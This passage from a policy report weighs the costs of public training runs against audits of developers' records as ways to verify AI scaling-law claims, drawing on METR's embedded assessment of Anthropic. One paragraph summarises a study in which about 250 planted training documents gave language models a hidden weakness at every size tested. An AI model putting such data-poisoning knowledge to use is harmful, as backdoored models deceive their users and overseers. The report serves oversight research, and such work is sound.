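| 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Marin's 535-billion-parameter model | 2.1 million | $6.2 million | 16 days |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4, by outside estimates | 14 million | $41 million | 107 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | Upper limit for most Claude models released in 2026 | 70 million | $207 million | 1.5 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | Somewhat below Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next large model | 702 million | $2.1 billion | 15 years |

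The third row is fairly consistent with independent evidence. In early 2025 Anthropic told Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2.95 an hour, $20 million to $50 million would buy between 1 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is close to the estimates for GPT-4.

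H100 rental prices have changed a lot within a few months. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that the price rose from $2.69 an hour to $3.28 in the month to early September because companies that could not get newer chips were renting old ones. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that by mid-October completed rentals averaged $2.74 on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53. More recently, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. At $2.69 to $3.53 an hour, a 10^26 FLOP run would cost between $189 million and $248 million.

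A bigger uncertainty is whether anyone would rent out enough chips in one place at those prices. Finishing a 10^26 FLOP run in 120 days takes about 24,000 H100 chips on one fast network, and hourly prices mostly reflect much smaller orders. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a deal in which Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s and part of a second one. If the whole sum were for the first data centre, the price would be $5.70 per H100-hour, and a 10^26 FLOP run would cost about $400 million. The true price is lower because the deal includes other chips, but Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium.

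Newer chips would not reduce the bill at current prices. NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell chip, rented for $9.52 an hour in late November, 3.2 times the price of an H100, but it is at most about 2.5 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic. A team would still need fewer B200s, and a run on fewer chips tends to break down less often.

### What the final run leaves out

The cost table covers only a single successful run. A test also needs small runs for the forecast, time for failures, and people to do the work. The estimate below is for a 10^26 FLOP test. Its staff and data figures are assumptions, and the staff figure assumes 30 people at $500,000 each a year.

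| Item | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final run at 40 per cent utilisation | 70 million | $207 million |
| Extra time for failures and slow running, as with Apertus | 60 million | $178 million |
| Scaling ladder of 25 runs, from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | 5 million | $15 million |
| Staff for two years | | $30 million |
| Data preparation and storage | | $10 million |
| Total | 136 million | $440 million |

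The second row makes the largest difference. Performing 10^26 FLOP would take 131 million GPU-hours at the rate the Apertus team expects for a repeat of its own run, including failures and downtime. A practised team might do much better, but it could do worse, because this run would be about 15 times larger than the Apertus run. The total also includes no money for a restart. If the loss became unstable halfway through and the team could not recover an earlier copy of the model, it would have wasted well over $100 million.

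Finding the recipe could cost more than everything in the table. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. It also covered trial runs, because Epoch AI counts only the run that produced each released version as final training. Epoch AI reports the same pattern at other developers. If final training also took 10 per cent of a public project's compute, the project would need about $2.1 billion even with perfect reliability.

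A team that only wants to test a scaling law should need far less than OpenAI's total, which covers research for many products, including ideas that failed. The team can start from an open recipe such as Marin's. Epoch AI similarly argues that competitors can copy a result for a fraction of the original cost once they know what works. But Marin has used its recipe only up to about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and a 10^26 FLOP run would be 37 times larger. The team would want at least one trial run in between, which at 2 × 10^25 FLOP would add $41 million, not counting failures.

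Training data is a smaller problem at 10^26 FLOP than at 10^27. At the largest Delphi model's ratio of about 25 tokens per parameter, a 10^26 FLOP model would have about 800 billion parameters and need 20 trillion tokens. Marin has already assembled 25 trillion tokens from open datasets. A 10^27 FLOP model would need about 65 trillion, so the team would have to find much more text or repeat what it had. Mixture-of-experts models need more data for the same compute. Nesov now assumes 60 tokens per active parameter for such a model, or about 32 trillion tokens at 10^26 FLOP.

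### Public and private budgets

The next table shows how many 10^26 FLOP runs each budget could cover at a rental cost of $207 million per run. The last row uses company plans that Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Amazon planned to invest about $220 billion during the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion.

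| Budget | Amount | Runs of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR operations centre, five years | $35 million | 0.2 |
| NSF and NVIDIA support for Ai2's open models | $152 million | 0.7 |
| Leadership-Class Computing Facility, which includes Horizon | over $400 million | about 2 |
| The NAIRR Task Force's full six-year plan | $2.6 billion | 13 |
| OpenAI's compute spending in 2026 | $50 billion | 240 |
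| Capital spending of four cloud companies in 2026 | up to $740 billion | 3,600 |

The last row gives only a sense of scale, because the companies' capital spending pays for buildings and for chips that last several years, while the price of a run is rent. The four companies together invest about $2 billion a day, roughly the rental cost of a 10^27 FLOP run. The $50 billion for OpenAI comes from testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, which Epoch AI cites. At that rate, OpenAI spends enough on compute to pay for a 10^26 FLOP run every day and a half.

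The public funders in the table are closer to affording a test than this comparison suggests. A complete 10^26 FLOP test at $440 million would have taken about a sixth of the money the Task Force asked for, but Congress never provided that money. The same test would cost more than 12 times the operations centre's five-year award. In Europe, the Commission's €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories could support such a test if governments made it a condition of their investment. Money is hardly an obstacle for smaller tests. Renting the compute for the three-team power-law experiment described earlier would cost about $106,000.

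Governments could rent chips from companies other than those whose claims they were checking. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025. The world total was equivalent to about 16 million H100s, enough to supply the chip time for a 10^26 FLOP run in under five hours. Much of what the five developers didn't use belongs to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which have their own interest in scaling claims, but smaller cloud companies also rent out chips. Governments may have less choice in future, because Epoch AI expects Anthropic and OpenAI to use a growing share of the world's chips. If the two keep expanding a third faster than the world total, they could use about 80 per cent of it within five years.

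### One reserved national machine

A government that already owns a large machine could set it aside for a test with little new money. Owned chips are cheap if they stay busy. Bristol's supercomputing director values Isambard-AI's chips at £25,000 each. Over a five-year working life, that is about 57 pence an hour per chip, before electricity, buildings and staff.

How large a run is sensible depends on the size of the machine. Isambard-AI could finish a 3 × 10^24 FLOP run in 16 days, a long but tolerable interruption for other users. A run at GPT-4's scale would take 107 days at best, or more than six months if it went no better than the Apertus run. A 10^26 FLOP run would occupy the machine for between one and a half and nearly three years, which is hard to defend for any single experiment.

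Solstice, the planned US Department of Energy machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips, could do a 10^26 FLOP run in about 12 days and a 10^27 FLOP run in under four months, assuming 40 per cent utilisation. It is the only national machine discussed so far on which a test at the top of the current frontier looks practical, but the obstacle would be getting the department's permission.

Buying a machine solely for tests makes less sense, because it would stand idle while teams planned their runs and studied the results, and its chips would lose value throughout. Reserving a fixed part of a shared machine avoids this. Ten per cent of Isambard-AI's time would supply about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP a year at 40 per cent utilisation, enough for a run the size of Marin's largest every year, with its ladder and a generous allowance for failures. The operator would need to give the team many chips at once for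 a few weeks, as the Swiss centre did for Apertus, because a steady tenth of the machine would take months to finish the same run.

### A shared international run

Several governments could split the $440 million cost of a 10^26 FLOP test. Five governments would pay $88 million each, not much more than the $75 million that NSF is giving Ai2. A joint project would also be harder for one government to cancel or to skew in favor of its own AI companies.

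Partners can pool money much more easily than machines. Chips exchange data constantly during training, and on Marin's cluster even the links between neighbouring racks were 18 times slower than those within a rack. Links between countries would be far slower still. Researchers have ways to train across distant sites with less communication, but these change the training recipe and could affect the loss. The final run should therefore be done on one machine, and one partner has to provide most of the machine time.

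The other partners could still contribute chips by training the ladder. Isambard-AI, Alps and JUPITER all use NVIDIA's GH200, so the small and large runs could use the same software and arithmetic. The 25 ladder runs would take about 39 days on the whole of Isambard-AI, or less if Alps took some of them. JUPITER could then do the final run in about four months at 40 per cent utilisation, or seven and a half at the utilisation Apertus achieved. Either would take up a very large share of the time on a machine that serves researchers and companies across Europe. If a gigafactory with 100,000 H100-class chips opens on terms that suit public research, it could do the same run in about a month.

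Before training began, the partners would have to agree on a recipe, a forecast and a definition of failure, and on who could stop the run and who would control the finished model. Those negotiations could easily take longer than the training. An international run is the most realistic way for European governments to reach 10^26 FLOP, but it suits claims that will still matter two or three years later.

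### Many medium runs

A government could pay for many runs of between 10^23 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP instead of one very large run. For example, four teams with different recipes could each train a ladder of smaller models and then a 3 × 10^24 FLOP model to test their forecast, with another 20 runs at 10^23 FLOP to measure chance variation. This would take about 10.4 million GPU-hours and cost $31 million, or around $57 million if every run went as badly as the worst case in Apertus's estimate.

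Runs of 3 × 10^24 FLOP are probably large enough to tell one scaling curve from another. The two made-up curves in the previous section differ in loss by about 0.046 at that size and by 0.063 at 10^26 FLOP. If chance variation is around 0.01, either run would probably identify the right curve, but the larger one costs 33 times as much. Extrapolating from the smaller run to most of the Claude models released in 2026 would also require a factor of no more than about 33, much smaller than the factor of 300 in Delphi's successful forecast.

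Testing several recipes would also make the result more general. Epoch AI argues that frontier developers tend to stick to proven recipes in their largest runs because a failure costs so much, while developers with less compute can take more risks. A public team spending $440 million on a single run would likewise choose the safest recipe it could find, but a team doing a dozen smaller runs could include an unusual recipe and learn whether scaling laws hold for that as well.

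Some evidence suggests that modest runs are enough to find improvements that matter at large scale. Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations in the initial training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. He concluded that even strict caps on compute would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, the compute used to develop the more demanding innovations has doubled every year, and developing a method takes less compute than showing how well it works at frontier scale.

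A programme of medium runs could miss methods that become useful only in very large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. A team that compared designs only at 10^20 FLOP would hardly notice the benefit.

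Tests at several sizes would catch a benefit that grows steadily, and a team could extrapolate the trend. In Davidson's example, if the saving rises by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in compute, it is about 1.8 at 10^22 FLOP and 3.1 at 10^24. Medium runs cannot rule out a sudden change above 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is the best reason to pay for a larger run. But a single frontier-scale run can detect such a change only for the recipe it uses.

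### Whether the frontier would move first

A 10^26 FLOP test on JUPITER would take at least four months, and preparation could easily add a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models grew four- to fivefold a year, though data on closed models has been scarce since early 2025. At that rate, frontier models would use 8 to 11 times as much training compute after 18 months. Epoch AI also found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the previous two.

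This objection is serious for a test of a claim about one particular model. It is less serious for a test of a scaling law, which describes a range of compute and does not become outdated when somebody trains a larger model. If the loss at 10^26 FLOP is far above a well-made forecast, the law has failed at that scale, regardless of how large frontier models are by then. A success would also remain useful, because a factor of 10 is a short extrapolation. Claims about capability become outdated quickly because they depend on reinforcement learning and other methods that change within months, so a slow public run is the wrong way to test them.

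Smaller tests are also faster. Marin finished its largest run within four months of getting the chips. A public programme with chips already reserved could finish a 3 × 10^24 FLOP run in about the same time and publish within a year of the claim it was checking.

### What other researchers would lose

A run at GPT-4's scale takes 14 million GPU-hours, equal to 1,400 of Britain's 10,000-hour Gateway awards. Isambard-AI already gets more applications than it can accept. Biologists and climate scientists could reasonably ask why testing a company's claim should come before their work, particularly when the company has far more chips and could supply better evidence itself.

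A 10^26 FLOP run would take too much time on a machine like Isambard-AI away from other research, so a government that wants one should rent chips or use a much larger machine. A run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP is more manageable. It would displace about 210 Gateway awards on public chips, or cost $6.2 million on rented ones, before allowing for failures. Renting would displace nobody directly, although the money could have gone to other research. The recent surplus of servers may make this a good time to sign a rental contract.

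A large run can also help language-model researchers who could never train such a model themselves, because they can study its intermediate models and logs, as they have with Delphi's. But this does little for a scientist who needed the same machine to simulate a virus.

### Finding people to run it

Few people have run training on tens of thousands of chips, and most of them work for the companies whose claims would be tested. Universities cannot match the enormous pay packages that, according to Epoch AI, Meta offered top researchers in 2025. Training Apertus required engineers from NVIDIA and the machine's manufacturer as well as the Swiss centre's own staff.

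The shortage is a strong argument against a single huge run, which would recruit a team for two years and then disband it, but much less so against regular medium-sized runs. Marin trained its 535-billion-parameter model with ten full-time staff at the organisation behind it, plus outside contributors. At the pay assumed above, a permanent team of 15 would cost $7.5 million a year, a little more than the chips for one 3 × 10^24 FLOP run. The team would get better with practice, and each point of utilisation it gained would make the next run cheaper. NAIRR and its British counterpart mostly pay for chips and not salaries, which makes such a team difficult to keep.

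### The danger of a public frontier model

A public 10^26 FLOP model could also be dangerous. Even with a weaker training recipe than Anthropic's, it might help people carry out cyberattacks or develop weapons, and nobody could recall the weights once they were public. Leaving out reinforcement learning would give limited protection, because that stage can add a great deal of ability for a small fraction of the original compute. The weights would also be easier to steal from a shared supercomputer with thousands of users than from a developer's private cluster.

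The test does not require releasing the weights. The team could publish the recipe, the forecast and the loss of every run, and let an approved assessor confirm the final measurement on the stored model. This would conflict with open-publication rules like NAIRR's, so the funder would have to write an exception. Outsiders would also lose the ability to repeat the measurement freely, which is one of the main strengths of Marin's tests.

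Publishing a proven recipe for efficient training at 10^26 FLOP would make it easier to train a dangerous model without being noticed. backslashN worries that Anthropic's low figure undermines proposals for international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large clusters, since a group with fewer chips might escape notice and still train such a model. A test can reduce this risk by using an ordinary recipe that other groups have already published, because it needs predictable training more than the best possible model.

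These precautions matter less for smaller runs. A 3 × 10^24 FLOP model with an open recipe would add little to what people can already download, since Marin and the Apertus team have publicly trained models with about that much compute or more. At some point between that level and 10^26 FLOP, a public project should expect the same scrutiny as a company. Anthropic once supported 10^26 FLOP as a starting point for regulation, but since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers' models, according to IT之家. A public run at GPT-4's scale would use twice that much compute, and a government that exempted its own model would find it hard to ask companies to comply.

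## Safety institutes and assessors: own machines or access to developers

Several governments have AI safety institutes that already test frontier models. An institute could check a scaling claim by training models on a public machine or by sending assessors to examine the developer's records. Training requires far more computing power than most of an institute's present work, while examining records requires the developer's cooperation.

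### Testing a finished model and training a new one

Institutes mostly evaluate finished models by giving them questions or tasks and scoring the results. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it reads or writes, a third as many as it takes to train on that token. An evaluation also usually uses far fewer tokens than a training run.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives an idea of the workload at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. It normally ran each task ten times per model, and its chemistry and biology tests each had more than 280 questions. Other evaluations use agents, which work through long tasks with tools and can use far more tokens.

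The table compares some evaluations with two training jobs from earlier sections. The evaluation figures assume a model with 200 billion active parameters, as well as particular token counts and a particular number of agent tasks. They also assume 10 per cent utilisation, compared with 40 per cent for the training jobs, because generating text one token at a time uses chips inefficiently.

| Job | Compute | H100 GPU-hours |
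|---|---|---|
| 280 questions, ten attempts each, 5,000 tokens per attempt | 5.6 × 10^18 FLOP | 16 |
| 100 agent tasks, ten attempts each, 1 million tokens per attempt | 4 × 10^20 FLOP | 1,100 |
| The same agent tasks with 100 million tokens per attempt | 4 × 10^22 FLOP | 110,000 |
| Power-law test by one team | 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 12,000 |
| One large training run | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 million |

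Evaluation is therefore not always the smaller job. AISI found that raising an agent's compute limit changes its measured ability and how fast the frontier appears to move. AISI explains that the extra compute can go into one long attempt, which gives the agent time to fix its mistakes, or into several shorter ones. An institute that wants to know the most a model can do has a reason to keep raising the limit.

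A safety institute rarely needs its own chips to test a closed model, because the model runs on machines that the developer owns or rents, and the tester sends it tasks over the internet. METR, the non-profit evaluator, says companies have given it both access and free tokens. An institute needs its own machines mainly to run open-weight models and to train new ones.

### What the institutes have

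Britain's institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government set up in 2023 with £100 million. At $1.30 to the pound and $2.95 per H100-hour, that sum would pay for about 6 × 10^25 FLOP if none of it went on staff. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. At that rate, Anthropic would spend £100 million in a little over a day.

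Access to national machines may be worth more to AISI than its budget. In 2023 the UK government promised the Taskforce priority access to Isambard-AI and Dawn, and said these computers would also support the new institute. Ordinary applicants must show that their project is new and serves government priorities, but ministers could simply decide that testing developers' claims is part of AISI's job.

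The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST. In the 2024 budget, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute. If CAISI spent $10 million entirely on H100 time, it could buy about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That would be enough for one 3 × 10^24 FLOP run and a modest allowance for failures, but would leave nothing for staff. For a serious scaling test, CAISI would have to borrow a machine from another part of government, such as the Department of Energy.

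The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In 2025 the Commission offered about €9 million for outside help with evaluating risks from these models, and METR says it gives the Office technical assistance. The Office's legal powers matter more for scaling claims. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand a developer's technical documentation, which must describe the training process and state the training compute. It can also evaluate the model itself and fine a developer that refuses to cooperate.

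AISI's blog, which covers many of its findings since February 2024, has no post announcing a study of how pretraining loss falls with compute. Its posts on scaling are about the compute that agents use while they work. In the joint projects listed on the blog, AISI and CAISI tested finished models, including OpenAI's o1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

AISI has studied pretraining for other reasons. In October 2026 it reported that filtering dangerous material out of the training data of open-weight protein models works, but that later training may undo the effect. A year earlier it studied data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful text in a model's training data, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 planted documents were enough to create a hidden weakness at every size.

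This work is close to a scaling test. The researchers measured how the attack changed with scale, but a team that can train such a series of models could also measure how loss changes. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model would have taken about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, twice as much as the final run in the proposed power-law test. Hazell includes the research among AISI's work on Isambard-AI, although Anthropic may have trained some of the models itself.

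### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best example so far of the other route, access to developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, until 29 October, and held about 15 interviews. Their combined effort equalled that of about two and a half full-time people.

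*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared. The list includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each, benchmark scores of unreleased models, and forecasts of a future model's results. An assessor checking a loss forecast would ask for much the same records. METR instead used them to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, and how much of the speedup came from AI doing the research.

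METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely performance on these tracks real-world ability. News coverage left out some of this detail. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

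The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

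METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, but calls the estimate substantially uncertain. A public training run could not have settled either question, because both are about what happened inside one company.

METR's access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that in the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

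The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy ties an early-warning threshold to the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. METR (2026) had also disagreed publicly with Anthropic in May, writing that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak survey of staff.

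### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR could also share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

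Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a good reason to hide a training recipe, but an assessor can check a scaling claim without revealing one. The assessor could report that a model's final loss was 0.4 per cent (a made-up figure) above the company's dated forecast without publishing the forecast, the loss or the compute. The public could then judge whether the forecast had been accurate, without competitors learning much from the percentage.

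The redactions are more serious because METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another assessor might have reached a different conclusion from the same records. Readers cannot tell which interpretation is better, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

METR also depended on Anthropic for the scope of its work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It accepted free tokens from Anthropic but no payment. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR disclosed all of this, which makes its report more credible, but the check of Anthropic's compute was left unfinished.

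### Embedded evaluators and the division of compute

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed evaluators from several independent organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Their tasks would include verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and tracking metrics such as how the company divides its compute.

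Having several organisations should help, since one could notice what another had missed, and Anthropic would find it harder to punish a single critic. But METR already had very good access, and its main problem was the limits on what it could publish. Embedded evaluators will face the same problem unless their agreements limit redactions or let a second body, such as AISI, read the full report.

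Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic has also published figures on its compute, which the company calls one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, Anthropic used 6 per cent of its AI research and development compute for safety research.

Sources disagree on what a second figure, 12 per cent, measures. 박 (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, gives it as safety's share of AI-led research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-led work. In any case, one week is a small sample, because a company's use of chips can change sharply when a large training run starts or ends.

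Anthropic published these figures on 17 September, while METR was working at the company. The dropped check could have tested whether the figures were right, and such a check need not be expensive. 박 says that Anthropic would have to publish its definitions along with the figures, and that someone would have to repeat the classification on a random sample. If an assessor sampled 500 pieces of work in proportion to their GPU-hours and found that 6 per cent were safety research, the true share would probably be between 4 and 8 per cent. Agreeing on the definitions would be harder, because a method that makes a model more reliable can serve both safety and capability.

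*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a fuller audit, in which companies would log every job with its GPU-hours and details such as the user, chip type, model and data. Dean and Larsen think that a company determined to cheat could defeat a basic version, but that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If they mean percentage points, the audit could detect a large shift away from capabilities research but would be too imprecise to check a claim that 6 per cent of compute goes to safety.

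The logs are meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, but they would also help test scaling claims. A complete log would show any small runs that a developer had left out of its fit, and an assessor could then ask for the losses from those runs.

### Comparing the two routes

METR's effort comes to a little over half a year of one person's work. At the $500,000 a year assumed for engineers in the previous section, that would cost about $260,000, excluding Anthropic's staff time.

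| | Training on a public machine | Examining the developer's records |
|---|---|---|
| Claims it can test | General claims, up to the size of the largest affordable run | Claims about the developer's own runs, at any size |
| Cost | $106,000 in chip rental for the three-team power-law test; about $440 million for a full test at 10^26 FLOP | About $260,000 for an assessment like METR's |
| Developer's consent | Unnecessary if the recipe is open | Necessary for both access and publication, unless a law overrides it |
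| Who can repeat it | Anyone with enough chips, if the team releases its recipe and data | Only another assessor with the same access |

Checking the developer's records is clearly better value than a public training run for testing a claim about a particular frontier model. A public run at 10^26 FLOP would cost well over a thousand times as much as METR's assessment and would still use a different recipe from the developer's. An institute should train its own models to test a general claim about how language models scale, because everyone can then inspect the result and no company can block it.

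Governments can reduce the need for developers' consent. The EU can already demand documents, and Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, and that governments and industry make sure evaluators have funding and enough access to models. Developers who choose their own evaluators may avoid the most demanding ones. A government could prevent this by assigning evaluators itself.

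Even an institute that relies mainly on access to developers would benefit from training some models itself. The people who found the errors in DeepMind's scaling law knew how such fits go wrong. An assessor who has trained a scaling ladder is more likely to ask about the fit's starting values, the learning rates and any unreported runs.

### Small runs on the developer's own machines

An institute could also choose a set of small runs and have the developer carry them out with its own recipe while observers watched. This would avoid the objection that an outside team had used a different recipe.

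Before starting a large model, the developer would write down its recipe and publish a cryptographic hash of it. The institute would then choose the sizes, amounts of data and random starting values for the small models. The developer would train them on its own cluster while observers compared the code with the recipe and recorded every loss. The institute would fit its own curve and publish a hash of its forecast for the large model. After training, an independent party would measure the large model's loss on text the institute had kept secret.

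The developer could easily supply the compute for this. A ladder of 25 runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would take about 5 million GPU-hours, or about three hours of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025. Forecasting a 10^26 FLOP model from that ladder would mean extrapolating by a factor of 100, well within the range of Marin's best forecast.

The developer could still cheat by tuning the small models badly, which would raise their losses and make the large model look better by comparison. The institute could guard against this by trying several learning rates at each size. The developer could also change the recipe during the large run, as Marin did, so the observers would have to stay until training ended or receive logs that the developer could not alter. If the developer wanted to improve the recipe partway through, it could finish training a saved copy on the original one.

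The public would learn the institute's forecast error and whether the developer had kept to its recipe, but could not repeat the test. The institute could invite a second team of assessors to choose a few more small runs, which would at least show whether the same curve fitted models that the first team had not picked. AISI would be a sensible body to try this, since it can practise on a national machine to which it has priority access and has already worked with Anthropic on a study of models trained at several sizes.
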